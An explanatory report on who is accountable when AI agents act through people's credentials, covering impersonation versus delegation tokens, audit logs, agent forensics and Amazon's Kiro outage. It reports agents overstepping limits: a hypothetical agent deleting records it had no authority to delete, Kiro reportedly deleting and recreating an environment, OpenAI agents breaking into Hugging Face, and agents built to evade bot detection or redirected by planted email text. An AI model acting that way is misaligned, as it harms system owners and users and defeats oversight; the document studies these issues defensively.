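# Who is accountable when an AI agent acts through a human's credentials

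## Accounts, credentials and what accountability means

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions in other systems to reach a goal someone has set. Agents book flights, edit code and update company databases, and many of them do it through a person's account. Suppose a customer database's log shows that Alice deleted 412 records on a Tuesday afternoon. Alice was in a meeting at the time. She had left an agent running under her login with an instruction to clear out duplicates, and the agent sent the delete commands. The log entry is correct in that her account deleted the records, but her manager and the customers will want to know more than that, and the log names only Alice.

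### How a name gets into a log

A computer system keeps an account for each user, with a name, a list of permissions and usually a history of what the account did. Authentication is the check that whoever is asking for access matches the account. A credential is whatever the system accepts as proof, such as a password, a code from a phone or a cryptographic key. The account holder is the person who received the credential and whose name appears in the log. Authorisation is a separate step that determines what the account may do once the check has succeeded. For example, Alice's account may delete customer records but not open the payroll. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) adds auditability, which means that everyone involved can inspect the credentials and verify that nobody has altered them.

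After a login, the server gives the browser a session cookie, a long random string that the browser sends with each later request in place of the password until the session ends. An access token does something similar between programs. When Alice lets a scheduling app read her calendar, the calendar service issues the app a token, usually for a limited set of actions and a limited time, and the app never handles her password. The usual standard for this is OAuth 2.0. An API key is a cruder credential, a fixed string that one program sends when it calls another program's interface (the API). It often gives access to everything behind that interface until someone cancels it. A service account belongs to a program, such as a nightly backup job, rather than a person, and the program logs in through it.

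Servers accept most cookies, tokens and keys from whoever presents them. If an agent sends Alice's session cookie, the server logs the request under Alice's name. Some newer tokens also require the sender to prove possession of a secret key. This stops a thief who has copied only the token, but not an agent to which Alice has also given the key.

Computer security has a word for what the name in the log refers to. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined a *principal* as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, "thus the unit of accountability in a computer system". The "thus" works only if one person stands behind each principal. Saltzer and Schroeder knew of exceptions, and had a term, "protection group", for a principal that several people use. Alice's account has become something like that, except that one of its users is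 a program. A good deal of security machinery rests on the same assumption. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) points out that rate limits, session rules and the alarms that flag odd behaviour all presume a single actor with steady habits behind each credential. (The foundation is a non-profit body that maintains widely used login standards.)

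### Four ways in

The simplest way to give an agent access is to let it use Alice's. She types her password into the agent's settings, or lets the agent control a browser where she is already logged in. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, a watershed. Operator typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser much as a person does. A website that receives such clicks in Alice's session has little evidence of whether she or the agent made them.

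Letting an agent use a person's credentials can cause harm well before anyone asks who is to blame. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it everything a doctor would get, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can handle only text, so it makes a diagnosis from the written notes and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the login had identified the user as a text-only agent, the portal could have flagged the video for a person to watch.

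An agent can also run on Alice's own laptop, under her login account. She may never hand over a credential, because operating systems generally give a program the permissions of the person who started it. The agent can therefore reach her files, her open browser sessions and any keys stored in configuration files. Many developers like to work this way. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), acknowledges that this is convenient but objects that it lets an agent impersonate the user with very broad access. The arrangement also weakens non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny having performed or approved an action. Alice can truthfully blame the agent for the deletions, but a colleague who deleted records by hand can falsely blame an agent too.

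Alice can instead grant the agent a token, as she did for the scheduling app. The token might let the agent read customer records and mark duplicates but not delete anything, and she can cancel it without changing her password. South and colleagues apply the idea to buying a flight. It is better for the traveller to authorise the agent at a booking service that already stores the card and enforces a spending limit than to paste a card number into the prompt. The service's log will show the agent as well as the traveller only if the token has a field that names the agent.

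Practice is often sloppier than the design. Members of the OpenID Foundation's working group had seen live systems that stored tokens valid for four months for agents to use. The group recommends lifetimes of minutes for most operations. An API key in an agent's configuration is even worse because, as NIST notes, a key does not prove identity and anyone who obtains it can call the service.

The remaining arrangement gives the agent a separate identity, with credentials and permissions that no one else shares. A log entry can then name both the agent and the person it acted for, as in "records agent 7, for Alice". NIST favours this for organisations, and wants the agent's identifier bound to the person or system that operates it. Many old service accounts lack this link because several people have the password and the employee who set the account up left years ago. The agent's *sponsor* is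 the named person or office that answers for it.

Real deployments mix these. A coding agent might run under Alice's local account, reach the company's code through a token and call the AI model with an API key. (According to the OpenID Foundation, direct access to most language models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, still required an API key in March 2026.) The agent's work can then appear in three logs under three different names.

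### What "who did it?" runs together

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines accountability as the property that lets someone trace actions uniquely to an entity, "which can then be held responsible". A log can help only with the tracing. Holding someone responsible takes a person or an institution with some power over them. Shirey adds that users of a system answer for their actions after someone has told them the rules and the penalties for breaking them. A person can put rules in an agent's instructions, but penalties such as losing a salary or a job don't apply to the agent.

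*Attribution* means establishing which person or program performed an action. *Accountability*, in the sense that matters to Alice's manager and customers, is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain an action and bear its consequences.

"Who did it?" splits into at least five questions if we add a few facts to Alice's case. Her manager wanted the duplicates gone by Friday, the IT department had connected the agent to the live database, and some of the 412 records turn out to belong to real customers.

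- *Who performed the act?* The agent did. It sent the delete commands while Alice sat in her meeting, and here the log misleads.
- *Whose authority was used?* Alice's, or more exactly the permission to delete that her employer had attached to her account. The log is right about this.
- *Who decided on it?* Alice decided that the duplicates should go. No human being decided that these 412 records were duplicates, because the agent's model picked them. If the agent had shown her the list and waited, the decision would look much more like hers. Even that has limits, since NIST warns that agents which ask for approval too often condition people to click "allow" by reflex, and a click of that kind is thin evidence of a decision.
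- *Who must explain it?* Alice has to explain why she left the agent unattended. She cannot explain why the database let an agent delete hundreds of records with no second check. The head of IT can, and ought to.
- *Who must pay?* Towards the customers, most likely the company. Whether it can recover anything from the agent's supplier turns on its contracts and on the local law of liability, the legal duty to pay or to suffer punishment for an action.

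The name in the log reliably shows whose authority was used, but it doesn't answer the other questions. This problem predates AI, since the log would look exactly the same if Alice had lent her password to a temp. But a temp could have chosen the records, deleted them and then explained the decision to the manager, so most of the questions would have the same person as their answer, and the company could dismiss that person. Software can perform an act but can't owe anyone money, so someone always has to connect the program that acted to a different party that answers for it. A log with only Alice's name in it doesn't identify that program.

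### Two meanings of "agent" and "principal"

Engineers and lawyers use the words "agent" and "principal" differently. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), the standard American summary of agency law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons. The principal agrees that the agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. An employee who signs contracts for a firm is an agent in this sense.

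*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) compares the legal text on agency with a standard computer-science definition, under which a rational agent selects the action it can expect to score best on some performance measure, given what it has perceived and already knows. The computer-science definition includes neither a principal for whom the agent acts nor a third party whom its mistakes might harm.

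The meaning of "principal" shifts even further. If the agent in Alice's case has its own identity, a security engineer would call the agent a principal. A lawyer would use the word for the party the agent acts for, which is Alice, or rather her employer, since Alice herself acts for the company. "The principal authorised the deletion" can therefore refer to different parties depending on who wrote it. The usages also mix. South and colleagues, in a paper about access control, write of "human principals", which is close to the lawyers' sense.

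From here on, *agent* alone means the software, and *human agent* means a person who is an agent under agency law. A *security principal* is any human or software identity to which a computer system can grant permissions and attribute logged actions. A *legal principal* is the person on whose behalf and under whose control another acts.

Legal scholars differ on how far to rely on agency law to govern software. Kolt uses it to identify what can go wrong when people hand tasks to AI agents, but doubts that its usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on systems that are so fast and so hard to interpret. Desai and Riedl stress that AI agents are fundamentally software and think that applying agency law to them directly is not the best way to manage them. They use the law to specify which harms to avoid, and look to software engineering for much of the remedy.

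### How common the practice is

Many people are in Alice's position, though there seems to be no count of them. NIST reports that giving personal and work credentials to agents "has quickly become a common pattern" and that it creates accountability gaps. NIST is most concerned about fields that depend on non-repudiation, such as financial transactions and the sharing of health information.

The post drew its topics from conversations with the industry and from public comments on a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Among many other things, the paper asked how to bind an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). But people who answer a call for comments are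 not a representative sample of firms, and "common" here has no percentage attached.

Members of the OpenID Foundation report that private equity firms use AI assistants that log in to email and document stores with partners' credentials to examine possible acquisitions, and that insurance companies use agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. In each case, the log attributes the agent's actions to the partner or adjuster. The foundation calls such credential sharing the most pressing security threat to agent systems. That ranking deserves some caution because the foundation names no firms and maintains some of the standards it recommends as the solution, but NIST describes much the same practice.

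NIST expects consumers to be the harder case. A company can register the agents its own staff use, but a shop or a bank has little or no control over the agents its customers bring, and may struggle to tell an agent from a customer. In its August post, NIST predicted that people will keep sharing their credentials unless the secure option is also the easy one. Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources out of the project's first phase. NIST followed the post in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

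## Acting as a person and acting on a person's behalf

When an AI agent deletes a record for Alice, the customer database may log the deletion under "Alice" or under "records agent 7, for Alice", depending on what is sent with the request. Engineers call the first case impersonation and the second delegation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), published by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues in January 2020, gives the usual definitions of both. It is a proposed internet standard for exchanging one access token for another.

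### Two definitions, two tokens

Suppose program A calls a service for person B. If A impersonates B, A has all of B's rights within some defined context and is "indistinguishable from B in that context". If B delegates to A, A keeps its own identity, and everyone involved understands that A represents B and that B has passed on some rights. Neither term applies to a program that acts only on its own behalf.

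Alice may have agreed to the impersonation, so the term doesn't imply fraud, and Jones and colleagues treat both arrangements as legitimate. It doesn't imply unlimited access either. A token can restrict the agent to one task, or expire after a single use, and the agent will still be impersonating Alice if the receiving system can't tell the two apart. Other systems may be able to. For example, the company's login server might have a record that it issued the token to an agent, while the database has none.

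Here are the main fields of a token that would let Alice's agent delete duplicates by impersonating her, followed by the line the database might log. ("Aud" is the service that should accept the token, "scope" lists what the token permits, and "sub", for subject, is the person it represents.)

```
{
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "records.read records.delete",
  "sub": "alice"
}

Tue 14:07:31  user=alice  action=delete  record=20881
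```

With delegation, the token for the same request has one more field, "act", for the actor:

```
{
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "records.read records.delete",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "records-agent-7" }
}

Tue 14:07:31  user=alice  actor=records-agent-7  action=delete  record=20881
```

Both tokens permit the same deletions, but only the second lets the database apply different rules to agents, because the first doesn't distinguish an agent from the user. The database could stop any agent that tries to delete more than fifty records in an hour or, as Haldar suggests in a blog post on AI browsers, bar agents from closing accounts and resetting passwords.

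An agent gets either token from an authorisation server, the system that issues them. It sends in a token that represents Alice and, if it has one, a token that represents itself. With Alice's token alone, the result can only be impersonation. With both, the server may still leave the agent out, because Jones and colleagues leave that choice to whoever runs the server. Alice's own token can carry a "may_act" field that names a party allowed to act for her, so that the server can turn away an agent she never approved. (Nested "act" fields can record further handovers.)

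### What the receiving system sees

The four arrangements from the previous section come out like this:

| How the agent gets in | What the receiving system sees | Which it is |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's password or browser session | Alice, plus clues such as the network address and the rhythm of the clicks | Impersonation |
| Alice's account on her own laptop | Alice | Impersonation |
| A token that Alice granted | Alice, often the application, and the agent only if a field names it | Either |
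| A separate agent identity | The agent, and Alice only if the request also carries her authority | Delegation, or the agent alone |

The last row can go wrong in the opposite direction, by leaving Alice out. If the agent logs in as "records-agent-7" with its own permissions, the database log shows which program deleted the records but not that Alice had set it to work. Haldar considers ordinary service accounts the wrong tool for a personal agent because the agent works on one person's data and the log should include that person.

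*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), a survey report that the Cloud Security Alliance produced for the identity software vendor Aembit, found that 31% of organisations let agents operate under human users' identities and 43% use shared service accounts. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* adds from the same survey that 36% give agents a dedicated identity and 12% are unsure which arrangement they use. Many organisations use several of these arrangements at once.

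In the same survey, 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish agent activity from human activity, more than twice the 31% that reported running agents under human identities. If the same organisations answered both questions, over half of those that couldn't tell the difference had not reported running agents this way. Shared service accounts are one likely reason, since an agent, a script and two contractors may all log in through the same one. So agents using people's logins are only part of the problem. The vendor that paid for the survey sells a product to address it.

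### Browsers and laptops

Token exchange only helps if a program asks for a token, and browser agents generally don't. When an agent that controls Alice's browser clicks "Delete", the browser attaches her session cookie. No authorisation server takes part, and an ordinary session cookie has no place for an agent's name. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) writes that such agents bypass all the controls that services have built around their programming interfaces, and that their actions are nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's.

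Websites get some clues about whether a visitor is a person or an AI agent. A browser sends a "user-agent string", a short text with its name and version, and every request comes from a network address. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Only seven had published stable user-agent strings and address ranges that a site could check. Six used strings like those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, much as a person would. For 21 of the 30, the review found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI was at work, which doesn't show that those agents hide it.

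ChatGPT Agent added a cryptographic signature to each web request, which a site can check against a published key to confirm that the request came from that product. If the site logged the result next to Alice's session, the log would name both Alice and ChatGPT Agent, which is most of what delegation requires. It would still not show which of her tasks the agent was working on or what she had told it to do.

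"Nearly impossible" now looks too strong. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, and recorded how 56 students and seven browser agents used it, with 1,000 trials per agent. Browser traits such as plugins and screen size did little to identify agents where several shared them, but behaviour helped a great deal. Some agents pasted text where a person would type it, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on these traits detected all seven agents, while the bot detection product from Cloudflare, a large web security company, detected one.

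The comparison favors the classifier, which was trained on recordings of the same seven agents on the same site. Wang and colleagues also expect that future agents may behave more like people. A site may infer from mouse movements that a visitor is probably Perplexity's Comet browser, but the agent has presented no identity that anyone could hold it to, and the inference provides no information about Alice's permission.

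An agent on Alice's laptop also bypasses delegation, because it runs with her local permissions and can use her access to remote services. If she once signed in to the customer database with a command-line tool, the tool may have saved a token on the disk. When the agent runs the tool, the tool sends that token, and the database records Alice as the user.

NIST suggests that local agents could run in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, which limits what they can access. But the remote log will still show the person's name unless the agent has its own credential inside the sandbox and the database accepts it.

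### Where the distinction gets difficult

The standard's definitions are clean because they involve one person, one program and one request. Real deployments often have more of each.

Many tokens have a "client_id" field, which identifies the application that requested the token. Suppose Alice's token contains "client_id: SalesHelper". The database can then identify SalesHelper as the application calling for Alice, which looks like delegation. But Alice may have clicked an ordinary button in SalesHelper, or any one of three agents she runs there may have made the call. Zitadel's *AI Agent Identity*, a post by a company that sells login software, points out that an application's identifier doesn't show which agent acted or under which grant, and that most services never log it. The identifier also may not lead to a known company. South's white paper says the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a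 widely used standard for connecting AI models to tools, let any client register itself automatically with no link to a developer or organisation. According to Zitadel, the November 2025 version of MCP recommends another method but keeps self-registration for compatibility.

It is not settled how specific the identification needs to be. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, distinguishes identities for users, for agents and for single tasks, and finds that which of them should own an action often varies by field. Booth and colleagues asked the public whether an agent's identifying data should be fixed or change with the task. For Alice's manager, "records-agent-7" may be enough. But if the agent ran twice that Tuesday, once with Alice's instruction and once with a colleague's edited version, an investigator needs to know which run took the action.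 Zitadel proposes a sensible test, which is whether the service and the audit trail can identify both the user and the agent in as much detail as the purpose requires.

A second difficulty is that a service may not record the agent's involvement even when the token identifies it. A database may read "act", apply its rule about agents and allow the deletion, but then write "user=alice" because its older log table has only one column for the user. The database handled the request as delegation, but its log makes the request look like impersonation. Jones and colleagues specify how a service should use the "act" field in access decisions but don't require it to keep a record. Zitadel acknowledges a version of this problem in its own product, which can issue tokens with an "act" field but calls both delegation and impersonation "impersonation". It records a "User impersonated" event when it issues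 the token, rather than an entry for each later action. The evidence that an agent was involved is then in the login provider's log, while the deletion is in the database's log.

An agent can act for a user who is not present. In the morning, Alice asks her agent to merge two customer records and watches it happen. At 2 a.m. the same agent runs a clean-up that she scheduled in March. Jones and colleagues allow for this second case by letting an authorisation server issue a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens when the user is no longer there. Both actions will be logged as "records-agent-7, for Alice". That is formally correct, since she authorised both jobs, but the entries don't show that nobody was present for the second. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, a post by another login vendor, describes agents that reuse a user's stored tokens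 in background work, and recommends asking for fresh approval on the user's phone before sensitive steps such as exporting a customer list. This adds a separate log entry for the human decision, but it requires Alice to be awake to respond.

If the night job belongs to the company, "for Alice" is wrong. The IT department may have wanted the clean-up and used Alice's authority because it was already there. In a white paper, South argues that an agent that spends weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits needs a lasting identity distinct from that of whoever started it. The agent in Alice's company might then need two modes, one in which it represents her and one in which it acts on a standing grant from the company. Cancelling access also gets harder, because the exchange standard does not tightly link the new token to the old one. Revoking Alice's original token therefore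 does not automatically stop an agent that has already exchanged it.

The definitions fit worst when an agent serves several people, because "sub" holds only one subject. In South's example, a chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a company chat channel. The officer is allowed to see everyone's salary, but others in the channel are not. If Bob asks what the sales team earns and the agent looks it up with the officer's token, the payroll system will record "finance agent, for the chief financial officer". That record correctly identifies the agent and the authority it used, but it omits Bob, and his colleagues can also read the answer in the channel. The agent could obtain a separate token for each person who asks a question, but that wouldn't determine what it may post to the whole group. South's white paper found no popular protocol that supports shared agents.

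### The case for proving a delegation

Earlier in 2025, South and a different group of colleagues had argued that third parties should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions it needs for specific actions. They call this authenticated delegation and propose building it from three tokens. The first is the identity token that a login provider such as Google already issues when a person signs in. The second gives the agent's unique identifier and may describe its abilities and limits. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when. A shop or hospital that trusts the login provider can check all three.

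A verifiable grant of authority would help most between strangers. South and colleagues imagine a hospital's agent submitting a claim to an insurer's agent. Encrypting the conversation keeps eavesdroppers out, but the insurer still needs to know that the other agent represents the hospital and not a fraudster with an invented patient. They also see a legal benefit, because agency law can bind a principal to an agent's unauthorized acts if a third party reasonably believed the agent had authority. A verifiable grant would give the third party better evidence of authority than appearances. Some developers might prefer to use a line of text in the user-agent string, but that isn't secure or verifiable enough for this purpose.

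South and colleagues list several drawbacks of their approach. The user may have to sign in separately at each service, much as when setting up a new email program. The login provider takes part in every check, so it could build a profile of what a person's agents do across the web. Signed credentials that the agent carries and shows directly would reduce that tracking, but less software supports them.

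A valid delegation token shows that an agent is present, but a missing token doesn't show that a person is, because an agent with Alice's password can still log in as Alice and present nothing. The scheme therefore identifies only agents whose operators want them identified, and a service that needs more has to find a way to refuse the rest. South and colleagues also want the user's signature to show that she knowingly granted the listed powers, but a signature proves only that someone used her key. If the key is stored on a laptop where the agent runs under her account, the agent might be able to use it to grant itself those powers.

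Even a genuine grant covers a kind of action rather than each choice within it, so Alice's token could not show that she had approved the deletion of these 412 records. The scheme would still leave her manager with fewer questions, because it would establish whose authority the agent used and which program used it.

### Why impersonation persists

Delegation has had a standard since 2020, but Zitadel believes the most common arrangement is for a person to paste a personal access token into the agent's settings. This is a long-lived key that a user creates in an account menu, and it often gives access to everything the user can reach. Zitadel gives no figures, but the claim is plausible for anyone in a hurry to get a demonstration working. The company's explanation is mostly about effort. Giving an agent one's session takes a line of configuration, while exchanging it for something narrower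 takes an afternoon and requires somebody to write down what the agent may do, which no protocol can supply.

Delegation needs an authorisation server that puts both the person's and the agent's identities in the token, and a receiving service that reads and logs them. Support for that combination is patchy. Some older services can identify only users. Others accept tokens but offer permissions that don't fit the task. Google Drive, in Zitadel's example, has no permission for "these three folders", so an employee who grants an agent read access gives it every file the employee can open, including forgotten ones that a colleague shared years ago. A company can instead give the agent its own Google account and share only the three folders with it, but Google will then have no record of the person the agent works for. The company could also build a connector that checks and logs each request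 itself, but that would take much longer than an afternoon.

An ordinary OAuth 2.0 token can have a narrow scope and identify the application. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, therefore goes too far when it claims that using OAuth unmodified for agents forces a choice between replaying the user's token and using broad, static API keys. But many websites have no programming interface for what Alice wants done. Haldar describes the choice there as between an agent confined to a few approved functions and one that has her password. Anyone who wants a general-purpose assistant will be tempted to give it the password.

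Agent developers also have a reason not to identify their agents, because websites block bots and an agent that identifies itself is easier to block. South's white paper raises the concern that well-behaved agents will be blocked along with scrapers. Staufer and colleagues note that Browser Use, an open-source agent, is advertised as able to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human", and that Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. A better token format won't change much as long as websites admit agents that look like Alice and block those that say they are acting for her.

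## Incident review: working out whether the person or the agent acted

When 412 customer records are deleted and the database log shows only "user=alice", investigators need other evidence to work out whether Alice or her agent deleted them. There is usually plenty. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents are no more anonymous than people, because they use the same accounts and networks and leave much the same traces. But different parties hold the evidence. The database has the deletions and the network addresses, Alice's laptop has whatever the agent saved there, and the company that hosts the AI model has a log of the model calls and the account behind them.

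An investigator first identifies the event, then lists everyone and everything able to use the credential at that moment, and separates the sessions. Next, the investigator matches the agent's own record against the other logs by time. The investigator can classify the act only after completing these steps.

### From a name to a session

To fix the event, the investigator writes down exactly what changed, when, and by which clock. "Alice deleted some customers on Tuesday" is too vague to check against another system. The investigator also needs to copy the evidence right away, because some of it doesn't last. Gruber and Hilgert examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine, in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026). When OpenClaw starts up, it deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 47%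 of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year, and detection and response took hours or days. If a review of Tuesday's deletions begins on Thursday, the runtime log may already be gone.

The possible users of Alice's credential include Alice, the agent, any helper agents it can start, scheduled jobs, other programs that saved her token, a colleague who knows her password, and a thief. OpenClaw keeps its scheduled jobs and stored credentials in known folders, so an investigator with the laptop can at least check those. Making such a list for a whole company is harder. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, paid for by the security vendor Token Security, found that 82% of enterprises had AI agents they did not know about.

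To separate the sessions, reviewers sort the entries under Alice's name by session identifier, device, network address and, on the device, process (the running program that sent the request). An agent that runs as its own program often has its own session, but one that controls Alice's browser shares hers. In that case, most of the evidence that distinguishes her actions from the agent's is on the laptop or with the agent's supplier.

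### What the agent's own record contains

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes three kinds of records an investigator needs. Timestamped activity logs should cover the user's prompts, the developer's standing instructions, outside material such as web pages, the model's written reasoning, and its actions. System documentation should identify the exact model version and any recent changes to it. Tool records should include each attempted action, any errors, and how the agent gained access, for example with the user's or the developer's credentials. Public incident databases mostly lack this material because they depend on news reports and voluntary submissions.

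Gruber and Hilgert tested how much evidence a real agent leaves behind. They installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine, gave it tasks one at a time, saved an image of the disk after each, and compared successive images to see which files had changed. The richest source was the session transcript, which contains the user's messages, the model's reasoning as far as the model provider releases it, and separate entries for each tool call's command and result. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript file.

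When OpenClaw hands part of a job to a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the main agent's instructions "user". An investigator who finds "user: delete these records" there could wrongly attribute the order to Alice. Transcripts can also contain tool calls and reasoning that never appeared on her screen, so they don't prove what she saw.

OpenClaw doesn't save some of the most useful information, the full text the model was given when it chose an action, and the files that fed into that text may have changed since. Rerunning the agent won't reliably show what happened, because it can act differently on the same request. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated a request for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks instead. So if a rerun didn't delete the real customers, that wouldn't show that someone else must have deleted them,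 because the original run still could have.

The model vendor may have a second copy of the prompts and responses, out of Alice's reach. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a policy violation. They also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending it if an investigation requires, and keeping logs longer where agents have access to things like shopping accounts.

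All this assumes the investigator knows whose agent to examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face contained the attack and began reconstructing it, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, and the attack was attributed only when the two investigations connected. They propose planting a distinctive string, such as an unusual reference code, where the agent will read it, and then asking model vendors to search their logs for it within a narrow window of time. In their tests, this method was nearly perfect when the agent's operator wasn't trying to evade it. It works only if the agent is still reading when the string is planted, and if the vendor hosts the model and cooperates. Even then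 it identifies an account, so a company would still have to work out which employee's agent had used it.

### Matching the times

The times and other details in the table below are invented, on the assumption that Alice's agent ran on her laptop and kept a transcript much like OpenClaw's.

| Time on Tuesday | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 13:52:08 | Agent transcript | Alice types "Clear out the duplicate customers" |
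| 13:58:30 | Meeting-room door | Alice's badge opens the door |
| 14:05:46 | Agent transcript | First delete command, for record 17302 |
| 14:05:50 | Database log | Session A, Alice's laptop, client "crm-cli", deletes record 17302 |
| 14:07:31 | Database log | Session A deletes record 20881 |
| 14:08:02 | Database log | Session B, Alice's phone, opens one customer record |
| 14:09:16 | Database log | Session A deletes the last of the 412 records |

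Session A deleted 412 records in 206 seconds, or two a second. That is too fast for someone clicking through the records one by one, but it doesn't show whether Alice or the agent chose the deletions. Alice could have ticked 412 boxes and pressed "Delete" once, and the program could have sent the same stream of commands. She could also have run an ordinary script with no AI in it.

The client name, "crm-cli", is even weaker evidence because Alice and her agent both use that command-line tool. Even "records-agent" would prove little, since a program can usually send whatever name its user gives it.

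Alice's badge places her in the meeting room, but a badge is also a credential, and she could have lent it to someone. Session B supports her account, because her phone opened a customer record during the deletions. A reviewer who sorted the log by username alone would see Alice reading a record at 14:08:02, between two deletions, and might conclude that she was working through the list by hand.

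The best evidence comes from matching the transcript with the database log. Suppose the transcript contains 412 delete commands for the same records as the log, in the same order, each timestamped four seconds earlier. The steady gap looks like a difference between two clocks. So long a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and it connects the agent to the deletions far more firmly than their speed does.

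The transcript could still be forged, since it is on Alice's laptop and she can edit it. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing it with the runtime log, because tool calls that appear only in the log may indicate tampering. The model vendor's copy would be a better check because Alice can't alter it. Few companies would go that far for an honest mistake over duplicate customers.

### Six classes of act

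Once the investigator knows who or what sent the command, they can ask how the act relates to what Alice wanted. Most cases fall into one of six classes.

| Class | What the evidence would need to show |
|---|---|
| Done by the person | The command came from Alice, and the agent's record has nothing to match it |
| Instructed | Alice asked for this act or knowingly approved it, and the agent carried it out |
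| Within the agent's discretion | Alice set a goal and left the agent to choose how to reach it |
| Beyond its authority | The agent crossed a limit that Alice or the company had set, whether or not the system allowed it |
| Induced by a third party | Someone else's text, such as an email the agent read, redirected it |
| Done with a credential nobody gave it | The agent used access that neither Alice nor the company had handed over |

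The deletions may fall into different classes. Suppose 380 of the deleted records were exact copies of others, 29 merely resembled another customer's record, and three belonged to customers with open orders, which the company's written instructions told the agent never to delete. Alice asked for the 380 deletions on any reading of her message. The agent had discretion over the 29, and some of those deletions were mistakes. It had no authority to delete the last three, but the database allowed it to because Alice's account had permission to delete any customer. Alice can fairly tell her manager that she never asked for the last three deletions, but she has to explain why she left the judgement about the 29 to software and didn't check it.

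Gruber and Hilgert use a coarser scale that runs from acts the user directly instructed, through acts the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, to acts the agent initiated. They also include an "indeterminate" class, which investigators should be willing to use. The classes can overlap. For example, if a malicious email induces an agent to exceed its authority, the review should record both the manipulation and the breach of authority.

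A recorded approval can show that the user instructed an act, unless they clicked "allow" by reflex, as NIST warns that people do. Anthropic reports in an engineering post that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of approval prompts, though most of those actions may have deserved approval. Sometimes no person approves the individual action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from late October an automated check would by default review actions in place of the user in new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans. In Anthropic's testing, the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. The check may well make the agent safer, but "approved" in a log could then mean that software approved the action, so the investigator has to find out which mode was on.

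The model's written reasoning can help with classification, but it may be incomplete. Gruber and Hilgert found the reasoning summaries from one Gemini model informative, but providers of leading models now release such summaries instead of the full text, and studies have found that models often leave out the cues that shaped their answers. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) instead traces an action back to the earlier inputs that contributed to it, and the inputs it identifies depend on the question. In its example of a reservation agent, asking why the agent chose a tool leads to a policy, while asking where it got the reservation number leads to a different part of the record. For Alice's agent, asking why it deleted anything leads to her message at 13:52, while asking why it chose record 20881 might lead to two customers with the same surname and postcode.

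### Amazon's Kiro incident

In mid-December 2025, an interruption hit Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times article based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, to make. Kiro had reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on (quoted in The Standard). A senior AWS employee said that the engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervention, and that there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Tom's Hardware).

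In a post on its news site, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) had been misconfigured, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, with or without AI, or with a manual action. It also said that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". It later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production (the live systems that customers use).

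According to Engadget, the company also described the permissions as broader than expected and the involvement of AI tools as a coincidence. PYMNTS reports that a spokesperson told another outlet that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action and that users configure what it may do.

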